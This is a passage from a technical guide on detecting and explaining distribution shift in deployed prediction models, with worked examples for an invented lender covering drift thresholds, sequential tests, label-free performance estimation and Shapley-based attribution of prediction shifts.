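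A less strict approach is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 0.05 / 50, the second with 2 × 0.05 / 50 and so on. It flags every input up to the last one that is below its limit. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0035 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, so the lender investigates four inputs. Bonferroni would flag only one. Benjamini-Hochberg helps most when a single event, such as a wave of layoffs, moves many inputs slightly.

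When nothing has shifted, every alarm is false, so the procedure again allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each day. For indefinite monitoring, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods such as SAFFRON, which gives each new test part of a limited error budget and adds to it after each discovery.

### Tests that remain valid under continual checking

An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance and a single look at the data. A team that checks every day and stops at the first alarm has many more chances of a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if the model is stable. Farran's monitor tracks calibration, so it needs outcomes, which the invented lender has to wait a year for. But the underlying method also works for approvals.

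The method resembles a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The lender wants to detect a fall in the approval rate from 56.5% to 51.5%, and it starts with an imaginary dollar. After each approval it multiplies its money by 0.515 / 0.565, or 0.912. After each refusal it multiplies by 0.485 / 0.435, or 1.115. If the approval rate is still 56.5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the lender makes no money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars to α. If the lender sets the alarm at $100, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often it looks.

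If the true rate has dropped to 51.5%, the money grows by about 0.5% per application and typically reaches $100 after about 900 applications, or just under three days. In this example, the money tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 54%, so slight changes don't set off the alarm.

The money shrinks while there is no shift. After a month without one, almost nothing is left, and once a shift begins, it would take about another month to win the money back. Farran solves this by opening a new bet at every step, each with a smaller stake than the last, and adding up the winnings. The stakes of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one dollar, so the guarantee still holds. But a late bet has to win more to make up for its small stake. If the lender opens one bet a day and the shift comes after a month, detection takes about a week instead of three days.

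The guarantee assumes independent applications and a known, constant approval rate. Weekend patterns make the rate vary, so the lender should use a separate reference rate for each day of the week. Farran's monitor doesn't need a known rate because it ranks each new value among all earlier ones. But its signal fades as post-shift cases accumulate, much as with a rolling window. In Farran's simulations, the monitor was also much slower to detect changes that affected only some kinds of case.

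### Thresholds from stable periods

A lender can set its own threshold, rather than copying one, by measuring how much its statistics vary when nothing is wrong. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw thousands of artificial samples from the reference shares, calculate the statistic for each and set the threshold at, for example, the value that only 5% of the samples exceed. This accounts for sample size and the number of bins, but it treats every application as an independent draw. Real applications vary more from week to week than these samples do, because of paydays, holidays and advertising.

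The invented lender can include some of this variation by resampling its own records:

1. Choose a stable period, such as six months without known faults, policy changes or unusual campaigns.
2. Build an artificial week from a randomly chosen Monday, a randomly chosen Tuesday and so on.
3. Compare this week with the reference month and calculate each statistic.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
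5. Set the threshold according to how many false alarms the staff can handle.

A threshold at roughly the 98th percentile gives one false alarm a year from a weekly check of one input. With 50 inputs, that becomes about one false alarm a week. Limiting false alarms to one a year across all inputs would require the 99.96th percentile, and six months of records is too little to estimate that reliably. The lender could instead accept one false alarm a month, or test fewer inputs. Drawing the days separately also breaks up swings that last several weeks, which makes the thresholds somewhat too low.

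An alarm threshold set at a percentile from a stable period filters out noise, but it still flags real shifts that don't affect decisions. The invented lender therefore adds a second condition. An input shift needs a response within three working days only if the statistic exceeds its percentile and the approval rate has moved by at least two percentage points overall, or by five in any segment or channel. The monitoring analyst logs other shifts for a monthly review. The second condition doesn't apply to missing data and impossible values, because they point to a fault even if no decision has changed yet.

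*Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a study of phishing detection, also derives its thresholds from a system's own training and calibration data. Drift up to the first threshold needs no action. Once a set number of cases exceed it, the operator retrains the system. Beyond a second threshold, the system reverses its prediction, on the assumption that it is wrong. That last step would not suit a lender, because an applicant's being unusual is no evidence that they will default.

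### How many applications a test needs

A threshold that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real shifts, so the lender needs to know the smallest change it can reliably detect. For a share such as the approval rate, NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives this formula:

- N ≥ [(z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

Here p₀ is the reference rate, p₁ the changed rate and δ the difference between them. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the test detects the change in 80% of cases.

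| Fall from 56.5% | Applications needed at the 5% level | Days, at 330 a day | Applications needed at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,800 | 15 | 10,500 |
| 5 points | 775 | 2–3 | 1,700 |

The last column shows the cost of a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, which roughly doubles the number of applications.

The formula treats the reference rate as exact, but the hypothetical lender estimated it from 10,000 applications. Once the sampling error in that estimate is included, the lender needs about 9,400 applications instead of 4,800 to detect a two-point fall, and about 840 to detect a five-point fall. A longer reference period can help a lender detect small changes as much as more production data can.

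### Testing the monitor with injected shifts

All these calculations assume that the monitoring software works as intended. To check this, the lender can alter copies of past applications and run them through a test version of the whole system, from the data checks to the message that reaches the responsible person. The table lists possible drills of this kind.

| Injected change | Expected result |
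|---|---|
| None | No more alarms than the thresholds allow |
| Segment shares as after the layoffs | Approval alarm within a week |
| One extra credit enquiry on every file | Alarm on enquiries |
| Scores spread out around the same average | Alarm on the spread, none on the average |
| Payroll data missing for 40% of website applicants | Alarm on missing data within a day |
| More defaults, same inputs | No alarm on the inputs |

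The invented lender would fail the payroll drill. Its website receives only one or two applications in an average hour, so the fault would add less than one missing value an hour, too few for the hourly check to detect. The lender compares channels only once a month. A daily count of missing values for each channel would reveal the fault, because about 13 of the website's 33 daily applications would lack payroll data instead of the usual one or none.

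The last drill is a control. An alarm would mean that outcome data had leaked into the inputs or that the test was faulty.

The lender should inject each shift at several sizes, as *Failing Loudly* (2018) did with small, medium and large distortions of images of handwritten digits, and compare the detection rates with those the sample-size formula predicts. If the reference rate is exact, a weekly check of about 2,300 applications at the 5% level should detect a two-point fall about half the time and a five-point fall almost always. If the software detects only a tenth of the two-point falls, it may be using a smaller sample or a stricter threshold than the lender thinks. Some of the injected shifts should build up slowly, because a comparison with the previous three months can miss gradual shifts.

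Privacy rules may prevent a lender from using real applications for such tests. *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards* (Du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie, 2022) describes how to create realistic artificial applications. Staff specify the overall default rate, how common each characteristic is and how much it multiplies the risk of default. They might specify that new customers are 2.7 times as likely to default as similar existing ones.

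With a single characteristic, the default rates can be calculated exactly. If 10% of applicants have the enquiry flag, flagged applicants are three times as likely to default and the overall default rate is 4.8%, then the rate for the others is 4.8% / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 4%, and the rate for flagged applicants is 12%. With many characteristics there is usually no exact solution, so the method is to simulate a large data set and fit a logistic regression to it. The lender can then change how common a characteristic is to produce covariate shift, or change its effect on risk to produce concept drift. Artificial data lack the gaps and odd formats of real files, so the lender should still run the drills for data faults on real records if it can.

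## Estimating accuracy and losses before outcomes are known

Even a well-tested alarm shows only that the inputs have shifted. The invented lender also needs to know whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it increases the model's errors or the lender's losses by more than a stated tolerance. The repayment records that would settle this can take up to a year to arrive, so the lender has to estimate the harm in the meantime.

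### Why many shifts do no harm

A shift does not change the error rate if the model does not use the input that shifted, or if it predicts equally well for the groups that grow and the groups that shrink. The error rate can fall if easy cases become more common.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to create harmful shifts in data on house prices, bike rentals, home-equity credit and health. They removed most or all of one group from the training data, so that the model would do badly on it, then included the group in the production data. Even with the true errors available, a sequential test found a rise in the average error in only 17% of these 7,273 shifts. Some of the other shifts may have done harm too slight for the test to confirm.

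The answer also depends on how the lender measures harm. In the one-input example, the lender approves 90 of every 100 reference applicants, and about 86 of them repay. Of the ten it declines, about one would have defaulted. If a correct decision means approving someone who repays or declining someone who would default, 87.6% of its decisions are correct. After the rival closes, accuracy falls to 75% because the lender declines more people with a 12% default risk, most of whom would have repaid. The predicted probabilities are still exactly right for both groups. The lender would do better to track the gap between predicted and actual default rates, or the money it expects to lose.

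### Importance weighting

Importance weighting reuses old outcomes but counts each old case according to how common its kind has become. Write ℓ(f(X), Y) for the loss on one case, which can be any number computed from the prediction and the outcome. The expected loss in production is then:

- E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(X) = Q(X) / P(X)

The lender's loans from the reference month are now over a year old, so it knows which ones defaulted. It proceeds as follows:

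1. Divide each segment's current share of applications by its reference share to get the weight. For people without a job, this is 25% / 20%, or 1.25.
2. Multiply the segment's old loans and old defaults by the weight.
3. Divide the total weighted defaults by the total weighted loans.

The table assumes that 70% of approved applicants in every segment took the loan.

| Segment | Weight | Loans | Default rate | Defaults | Weighted loans | Weighted defaults |
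|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, $50,000 or more | 0.80 | 2,800 | 3% | 84 | 2,240 | 67 |
| Employed, under $50,000 | 1.17 | 945 | 7% | 66 | 1,102 | 77 |
| Not employed | 1.25 | 210 | 12% | 25 | 263 | 32 |
| All borrowers | | 3,955 | 4.4% | 175 | 3,605 | 176 (4.9%) |

The expected default rate rises from 4.4% to 4.9%. If the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default, it expects to lose $0.82 million on the $28.0 million it lends in the current month, compared with $0.84 million in the reference month. Its first year's interest falls by $0.30 million. On this estimate, the layoffs cost the lender money almost entirely because it lends less.

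Suppose the layoffs have also made people with unchanged inputs riskier, so that default rates rise by a third in every segment, to 4%, 9.3% and 16%. The true rate is then 6.5% and the loss is $1.09 million. But the estimate stays at 4.9%, because the segment shares and the old outcomes are the same as before. Better weights would not help, because current inputs alone cannot reveal this kind of concept drift. Weighting can also fail when a data fault caused the shift.

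Where the relation has held, the estimate is fairly precise. Chance variation in the old outcomes typically moves the 4.9% figure by about 0.4 percentage points. The rise of just under half a point is more certain, to within about 0.1 points, because the same loans are used to calculate both the old and new figures.

Large weights make the estimate much less reliable. If a group grows from 1% of borrowers to 20%, about 40 old loans determine a fifth of the estimate, and the 3,955 loans are then only about as precise as 850 unweighted ones. For applicants from a new comparison website, there may be no old loans, so the weight is infinite. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the usual statistical guarantees for weighting become uninformative in this situation.

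With many inputs, the lender can't count how common each combination is. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by matching a limited set of statistics. It weights the old cases as equally as possible while making their statistics match those of the new data. The weight of case i is proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)), where Φ lists the chosen statistics and the computer finds the coefficients ξ. If the lender matches only the three segment shares, it gets the same weights as before, 0.80, 1.17 and 1.25.

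Approvals also depend on how widely the scores are spread, so the paper's method matches the share of cases in each of ten bins, rather than only the averages, for every input and for the model's own predictions. The paper reports error estimates 30 to 70% better than those of earlier methods. It also states that no reweighting method can be expected to work if no single model could predict well in both periods.

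### Estimates from predicted probabilities

A calibrated model already contains an estimate of its own errors. The lender can add up the predicted probabilities over its current applications:

- Expected default rate among approved applicants = average of f(x) over those applicants
- Expected number of correct decisions = Σ (1 − f(x)) over approved applicants + Σ f(x) over declined applicants

*Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)*, from the documentation of the monitoring tool NannyML, describes how to estimate a whole confusion matrix this way. A confusion matrix counts the correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, and most performance measures can be calculated from it.

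The key assumption is that the probabilities are right for current applicants, and the lender has reason to doubt it. The lender approves only people with a predicted risk below 10%, yet 12% of its borrowers without a job defaulted. Suppose their predicted risk averaged 8%, while the predictions for the other segments were correct. The model would have predicted about 17 defaults in this small segment instead of 25. Across all reference loans, the error was only 0.2 percentage points, so the lender could easily have missed it. For the current month, the unadjusted probabilities give an estimated default rate of 4.6%, compared with 4.9% from weighting actual defaults.

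*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows with a synthetic example that probabilities corrected on reference data can become miscalibrated under covariate shift. Suppose the lender's model predicts a 5% default risk for a group that is half salaried workers, who default at 3%, and half self-employed people, who default at 7%. The prediction is right on average. If the self-employed grow to 80% of the group, the default rate rises to 6.2%, but the model still predicts 5%.

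*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches to deal with this. Its method, PAPE, weights the reference cases by how closely they resemble production cases, recalibrates the model on the weighted cases, and then adds up the probabilities. In the example, self-employed people get a weight of 1.6 and salaried workers 0.4, so the corrected prediction is 6.2%.

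In slides about the work, Kivimäki (2025) reports tests on more than 900 combinations of US census data sets and models. PAPE gave the best estimates of all three performance measures in the comparison, including accuracy. Kivimäki adds that PAPE isn't guaranteed to work under concept drift or for inputs outside the range of the reference data. Importance weighting has the same two weaknesses.

### Disagreement between models

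Several models can fit the same training data about equally well but differ in their predictions for applicants unlike those in the data. They tend to agree on applicants who resemble those in the training data, because that data constrains their predictions. A rise in disagreement between the models can therefore be a sign of rising error.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a monitor of this kind called D3M. It works in three stages:

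1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer holds a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single value. Drawing from this distribution produces many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of m held-out reference cases, draw 5,000 sets of predictions and record the largest share that disagrees with the main model. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
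3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same figure for m production cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded values.

If ȳᵢ is the main model's prediction for case i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ the prediction in draw k, the statistic is:

- φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

After the second stage, the operator needs only the network and the 1,000 recorded values, not outcomes or the training data. This is useful for a hospital that is not allowed to keep patient records on the device that runs the model.

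The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. A heart disease model moved from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. An image classifier received newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10.1), and a cancer detector received tissue slides from a different hospital (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of batches in which D3M raised an alarm.

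| Data | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| New photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 cases the results are excellent, but with 50 or fewer they vary widely between training runs, especially for heart disease. In batches of 50, an ordinary classifier test detected the heart disease shift 98% of the time but the new photographs only 4% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method that trains additional models during monitoring, did better than D3M on both data sets with batches of 50, with detection rates of 82% and 83%.

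D3M's ability to ignore harmless shifts matters more here. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. The mix of patients changed, but the model's performance hardly did. D3M raised few alarms, while other detectors raised more. In a second test, a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 made predictions for people over 85. Its performance clearly dropped, and D3M and the other detectors all detected the change.

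The detection rates probably overstate somewhat how well D3M would work in practice. They include only training runs whose false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%, and the researchers kept training until they had ten such runs. A lender could apply the same filter, since it needs only reference data. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, which a lender can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The 10% limit applies to each batch, so checking one batch a week could produce about five false alarms a year.

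D3M's theoretical guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and that disagreement is higher in production than in the reference data. If errors rise but disagreement does not, D3M's detection rate is hardly higher than its false-alarm rate, however many cases it has.

The invented lender would have another difficulty with D3M, which takes the most likely outcome as the main prediction. For nearly every applicant, that is repayment. A draw disagrees with that prediction when it comes out as default, so the statistic would largely follow the average predicted risk. It could rise after the layoffs even if every probability were right. A more useful version would count the applicants whom different models place on different sides of the 10% cut-off.

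### Sequential tests for harmful shift

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses true outcomes, which may arrive late. It compares the average loss since monitoring began with the loss on the reference data, and raises an alarm when:

- L_t > U₀ + ε

Here L_t is a lower confidence bound on the average production loss after t cases, U₀ is an upper bound on the reference loss, and ε is the tolerance. The lower bound remains valid however often the operator checks it, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The test requires no assumption about the kind of shift, and it covers concept drift.

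This generality makes the test conservative. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound, the lender could say with 95% confidence only that its reference default rate, measured at 4.4%, is below 6.4%. Even with the tolerance set to zero, a true rate of 6.5% would barely exceed that bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that account for the variance of the losses. These are much tighter when most losses are zero.

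An average over the whole monitoring period also reacts slowly to late changes. If the tolerance is one percentage point and the default rate rises by two points after a normal year, the running average takes another full year to exceed the tolerance. One remedy in the paper is to start a new test at every point in time, but the operator then has to plan for occasional false alarms, because the probability of ever having one no longer has a fixed limit.

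The 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues does not need production outcomes. A second model learns to predict the size of the first model's errors. Its predictions are usually poor, but it only has to separate large errors from small ones. The method uses labelled reference data to choose a threshold for predicted error, so that at least 80% of the cases above it have large errors. It then counts the production cases above that threshold. The guarantee against false alarms holds if cases with a small error but a high predicted error do not become more common in production, which nobody can verify without outcomes.

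In the experiments with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Shifts caused by real differences between US states and years were harder to detect. For models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, although only about 2% of its alarms were false.

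D3M doesn't need a separate model of the errors and can work with 10 to 200 cases, but it has no guarantee that holds under continual checking. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has that guarantee but needs a small number of true outcomes.

### A few true labels combined with predictions

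Prediction-powered risk monitoring suits situations where someone can find out the true answer quickly but at a cost. A card company, for example, can ask an investigator whether a payment was fraudulent. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of current cases and obtain their true labels.
2. Let a second model predict the labels of all cases, and calculate the first model's loss against these predicted labels.
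3. Correct the result by the difference between true and predicted loss in the sample.
4. Update the bounds and apply the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

With η for the weight given to the predictions, the estimate for each period is:

- η × (average predicted loss, unlabelled cases) + (average true loss, sample) − η × (average predicted loss, sample)

Suppose the card company has investigators check 200 of 10,000 payments. The second model predicts that the fraud model is wrong on 3% of the unchecked payments and on five (2.5%) of the checked ones. The investigators find eight errors (4%) in the sample. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 3% + 4% − 2.5%, or 4.5%. An estimate from the investigators' findings alone would have a typical chance error of 1.4 points. The combined estimate has a typical chance error of about 0.9 points if all five predicted errors are among the eight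 real ones.

The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the second model is bad, because the true labels correct its average error. A bad model can only delay the alarm, and the monitor limits the delay by lowering η when past predictions have been uninformative. Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free, but it requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current ones, so the correction will be wrong if investigators check only suspicious payments.

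The three case studies cover images with increasing noise, a language model that answers questions, and a receiver in a wireless network. In the first two studies, each time step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The delays in the table are measured from when the true error exceeded the tolerance.

| Case | Delay with predictions and true labels | Delay with true labels only |
|---|---|---|
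| Noisy images | 160 steps | 200 steps |
| Language model | 220 steps | 250 steps |

A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the image test. In the wireless case, the predictions again made the alarm come earlier on average. The quality of the second model also affected how soon the alarm came. For the language model, the alarm took an average of 450 steps with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and 509 with the smallest model tested.

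These are modest gains of 12 to 20%, and the experiments allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A company that wants a stricter limit would have to wait longer with either method. The invented lender can't use the method for defaults, because no expert can say today whether a borrower will stop paying in ten months.

### Outcomes from approved applicants only

The 4.9% estimate describes the people the lender approves, so using it for all applicants would introduce a large bias. The lender approves 15% of applicants without a job, and 12% of those default. If the declined 85% would default at 25%, the rate for the whole segment is about 23%. Giving the segment more weight doesn't help, because the old records contain no outcomes for the people the lender declined.

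The problem remains with finer segments, but in a different form. If a fixed model makes every decision from recorded inputs, people with identical inputs are either all approved or all declined. The lender can then estimate risk for the kinds of people it approves, but it has no cases to weight for the kinds it declines. If staff override the model because of something they notice in an interview, estimates can be biased even among people with identical inputs, because those the staff approve may be safer than those they decline.

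A lender that tightens its cut-off will see fewer defaults even if its model has become worse. The default figures also exclude the 500 people refused because of the payroll fault, however many of them would have repaid. A planned change to the cut-off is risky too, because it would admit people unlike past borrowers. In the Monedo data described earlier, the typical error from relying on accepted applicants was nearly as large as the invented lender's entire default rate. The lender can get the missing information only from outcomes for people it would normally decline, for instance by granting a few loans at random.

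### Missed first payments

Early payment behaviour gives the lender its best chance of noticing concept drift within weeks. Suppose that, based on loans from the year before the layoffs, the lender expects 1.3% of borrowers with the current mix of segments to miss their first payment, or about 46 of the 3,502 new loans. If that risk has risen by a third, like the risk of default, about 61 borrowers will miss it. Chance alone would produce at least that many in only about 2% of months. A second month at the same level would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

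Translating this into a default rate is harder. Suppose 40% of borrowers who miss the first payment later default, and 4.4% of those who make it. The lender can update the share of missed payments and leave these two rates alone:

- 1.73% × 40% + 98.27% × 4.4% ≈ 5.0%

This is far below the true 6.5%, because the calculation assumes that everyone who paid on time is as safe as before. If the lender instead assumes that all defaults rise in proportion to missed first payments, it gets 6.5%. The lender can use older loans to check which assumption has worked better.

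The early figures can also change for other reasons. A fault in setting up direct debits makes reliable borrowers miss a payment, while a payment holiday hides borrowers who are struggling to repay. The early figures also miss later problems, such as a borrower who makes the first payment on time but loses their job in month eight. The lender should therefore add later checks, such as the share of loans two payments behind after six months.

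Even complete outcomes may not reveal a moderate change in the relation between inputs and default. Shoeibi and colleagues altered the outcomes of some 2016 Lending Club loans according to a fixed rule and trained new models on the altered data. If the relation has changed, a new model should rank borrowers better than the one from 2013. The new model was clearly better for only one of three types of model, and only when the rule had changed 9.2% of the outcomes, rather than 1.5% or 4.6%.

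### Choosing a method

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) notes that estimating performance without outcomes is possible only under additional constraints. An operator therefore has to consider which assumption is plausible for the particular shift, how long outcomes take to arrive, and how much a label costs.

| Situation | Suitable method | What has to be true |
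|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive quickly for most cases | Sequential test on true losses | The cases with outcomes represent all current ones |
| True labels are quick but expensive | Small random sample combined with predictions | The sample is random |
| Outcomes take months, and only the mix of cases seems to have changed | Importance weighting or recalibrated probabilities | The relation between inputs and outcomes is stable, and old cases cover the new ones |
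| As above, but the operator can't keep the training data | D3M | The relation is stable, and disagreement rises with error |
| Outcomes take months, and the relation may have changed | Early signs such as missed payments | Early signs still predict the final outcome |

For the invented lender, the twelve-month delay rules out the first two methods. Weighting is easy to do and explain, but it assumes that default rates within segments stay the same. That is doubtful after a wave of layoffs, since people who still have jobs may soon lose them. The lender can check how much default rates within segments rose in earlier downturns. If the worst rise was about a third, it should report an expected default rate of 4.9% to 6.5% and a loss of $0.82 million to $1.09 million, and narrow the range as the first payments fall due.

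## Finding which changes in the population moved the predictions

The lender has to wait for repayments to learn how the layoffs affected its losses, but it can already explain how they affected its approvals. The approval rate fell from 56.5% to 51.5%. Over the same period, fewer applicants had a job, and fewer of those with a job earned $50,000 or more. To know which change mattered more, the lender has to divide the five-point drop between them. The same question comes up with any prediction shift, meaning a change in the average or the distribution of a model's outputs.

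### Why ranking inputs by drift score is not enough

The input with the highest PSI isn't necessarily the one that moved the predictions. In the earlier comparison of drift measures, the highest PSI came from the move from computers to phones, which changed no decisions. A drift score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a shift raised or lowered approvals.

A list of the inputs that drifted may omit the ones that moved the predictions. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, give an example with three inputs and three cases. Each input takes the values 1, 2 and 3 both before and after the shift, but in different combinations. Every input therefore has a drift score of zero, yet the average prediction falls from 8.7 to 7.7.

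A classifier trained to tell the two periods apart can detect changes in the population, but the inputs it relies on most are not necessarily the ones that moved the predictions. Shanbhag and colleagues built an artificial model that predicts salaries and adds $20,000 for people in Springfield. They then simulated a fault that changed the city's name to "springfield", which the model didn't recognise, and the average prediction dropped. Ranking the inputs by their importance to the classifier correctly put location first. But when the researchers also shifted years of experience, each of which adds only $100 to a predicted salary, the ranking put experience first. Their own method, which measures effects on the predictions, still identified location.

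### Dividing the five-point fall by hand

ShapShift, the method that Bewley and colleagues developed at J.P. Morgan AI Research, measures effects on predictions too, but it attributes them to changes in subgroups instead of whole inputs. Its factors are conditional probabilities, each of which gives the share of one group that also belongs to a smaller group. The invented lender needs two of them:

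- Employment share, P(employed), which falls from 80% to 75%.
- High-earner share, P($50,000 or more | employed), which falls from 62.5% to 53.3%.

Together they determine the size of all three segments. The lender can therefore calculate what its approval rate would be if only one of them had changed, using the segments' approval rates of 80%, 45% and 15%.

| What changes | Calculation | Approval rate |
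|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 × (0.625 × 80% + 0.375 × 45%) + 0.20 × 15% | 56.50% |
| Employment share only | 0.75 × (0.625 × 80% + 0.375 × 45%) + 0.25 × 15% | 53.91% |
| High-earner share only | 0.80 × (0.533 × 80% + 0.467 × 45%) + 0.20 × 15% | 53.93% |
| Both | 0.75 × (0.533 × 80% + 0.467 × 45%) + 0.25 × 15% | 51.50% |

The effect of each change depends slightly on the order in which the changes are made. If the employment share changes first, it lowers the approval rate by 2.59 points, but if it changes after the high-earner share, it lowers the rate by only 2.43. The Shapley value is the average effect over all orders, which is 2.51 points for employment. For the high-earner share, it is 2.49 points, the average of 2.57 and 2.41. The two values add up to the five-point drop.

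With any number of factors, the Shapley value of factor c is:

- φ(c) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [μ(S ∪ {c}) − μ(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't include c. μ(S) is the average prediction when the factors in S have their production values and all others have their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S change before c.

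The lender shouldn't treat the difference between 2.51 and 2.49 as meaningful, because with 10,000 applications a month, chance typically moves the employment figure by about 0.3 points and the high-earner figure by about 0.2. Shanbhag and colleagues recommend repeatedly resampling both data sets to put confidence bounds on such results.

### Why the factors are conditional probabilities

If the calculation uses each segment's share of all applicants, it needs a rule for how the other shares change when one does. For example, if the lender lowers the share of higher earners from 50% to 40%, it has to add ten points to other segments so that the shares still total 100%. The approval rate is 53% if it adds them all to the lower earners, and 50% if it adds them all to people without a job. Bewley and colleagues know of no good reason to prefer one rule over another. In one of their examples,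 the calculation attributed part of a shift to a subgroup whose share had stayed the same.

Conditional probabilities avoid this problem because the lender can change the share of applicants who are employed without changing the share of high earners among employed applicants. The result is always a possible population. Methods that swap one input at a time between old and new cases don't guarantee this, and may create an applicant with no job and an $80,000 salary.

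Decision trees are a natural source of conditional probabilities. Each split is a yes-or-no test, and each leaf gives a fixed prediction. The share of cases that reaches a leaf is the product of the conditional probabilities along the path, so these probabilities fully determine the tree's average prediction. If the deployed model is a single tree, ShapShift therefore explains the whole shift in its average prediction exactly. For example, one tree predicted Californian house prices that were on average $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. Two splits accounted for more than half of this difference, and one of them separated homes with more than six rooms from the rest.

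### Forests, neural networks and the unexplained part

Few lenders use a single tree. Random forests and boosted trees combine the predictions of many, so two applicants in the same leaf of one tree can get different predictions from the whole model. Bewley and colleagues deal with this by taking one tree from the model and measuring the whole model's average prediction in each of its leaves, before and after the shift. They treat the change in these leaf averages as one more factor, whose Shapley value is the unexplained part:

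- Unexplained share = 100% × |φ(leaf averages)| / |total change in the average prediction|

The invented lender's segments work like a tree with three leaves, and so far the approval rate in each leaf has been constant. In an earlier variation, the lower earners also had more credit enquiries, and the lender approved 40% of them instead of 45%. The overall rate then fell by 6.75 points. With three factors there are six possible orders, and averaging over them gives these results:

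| Factor | Change in approval rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Employment share | −2.46 |
| High-earner share | −2.66 |
| Leaf averages (unexplained) | −1.63 |

The unexplained share is 24%, which suggests the tree lacks an important split. Suppose the lender approves 60% of lower earners with few enquiries and 15% of those with many, and the proportion with few enquiries has fallen from 66.7% to 55.6%. If the lender adds this split, the approval rate within each leaf is constant again, and the unexplained 1.63 points are attributed to enquiries.

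With a forest, the researchers repeat the calculation for every tree and keep the tree with the smallest unexplained share. They tried this on a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant. The average predicted probability was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for cases from January 1989. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4% for the best tree to 31.2% for the worst, with an average of 11.5%. In the best tree, most of the fall came from a larger proportion of cases with a low value for "normal nucleoli", one of nine cell characteristics in the data. The search took 1.13 seconds.

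However, a small unexplained share can be misleading because changes in different leaves can cancel out. If the lender approved 40% of lower earners instead of 45%, but 83.6% of higher earners instead of 80%, the unexplained share would be close to zero. Choosing the best of 100 trees makes this cancellation more likely, so the lender should also check how much the average has changed in each leaf.

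A neural network contains no trees, so ShapShift grows a surrogate, a small decision tree that stands in for the model. Surrogates usually try to imitate the model's predictions. This one instead looks for groups in which the model's average prediction is the same before and after the shift. It chooses splits that minimise the sum, over all leaves, of:

- (P(leaf) + Q(leaf)) × |average prediction in the leaf before − average prediction after|

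This sum counts every difference as positive, so changes in different leaves can't cancel out. For a network that predicted diabetes, a ten-leaf surrogate of the usual kind left 73% of the shift unexplained, compared with 8.1% for one grown with the new rule. The improvement was moderate on home-equity loan data.

### Evidence from US Census data

Bewley and colleagues also ran a larger test with 250 shifts in US Census data. Each shift compared two random combinations of state and year, such as Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017. Each model predicted one of five things, including whether someone had a job or a long commute. The average unexplained share was below 6% for every type of model, using trees with only eight leaves and so seven conditional probabilities. A few shifts were much harder to explain.

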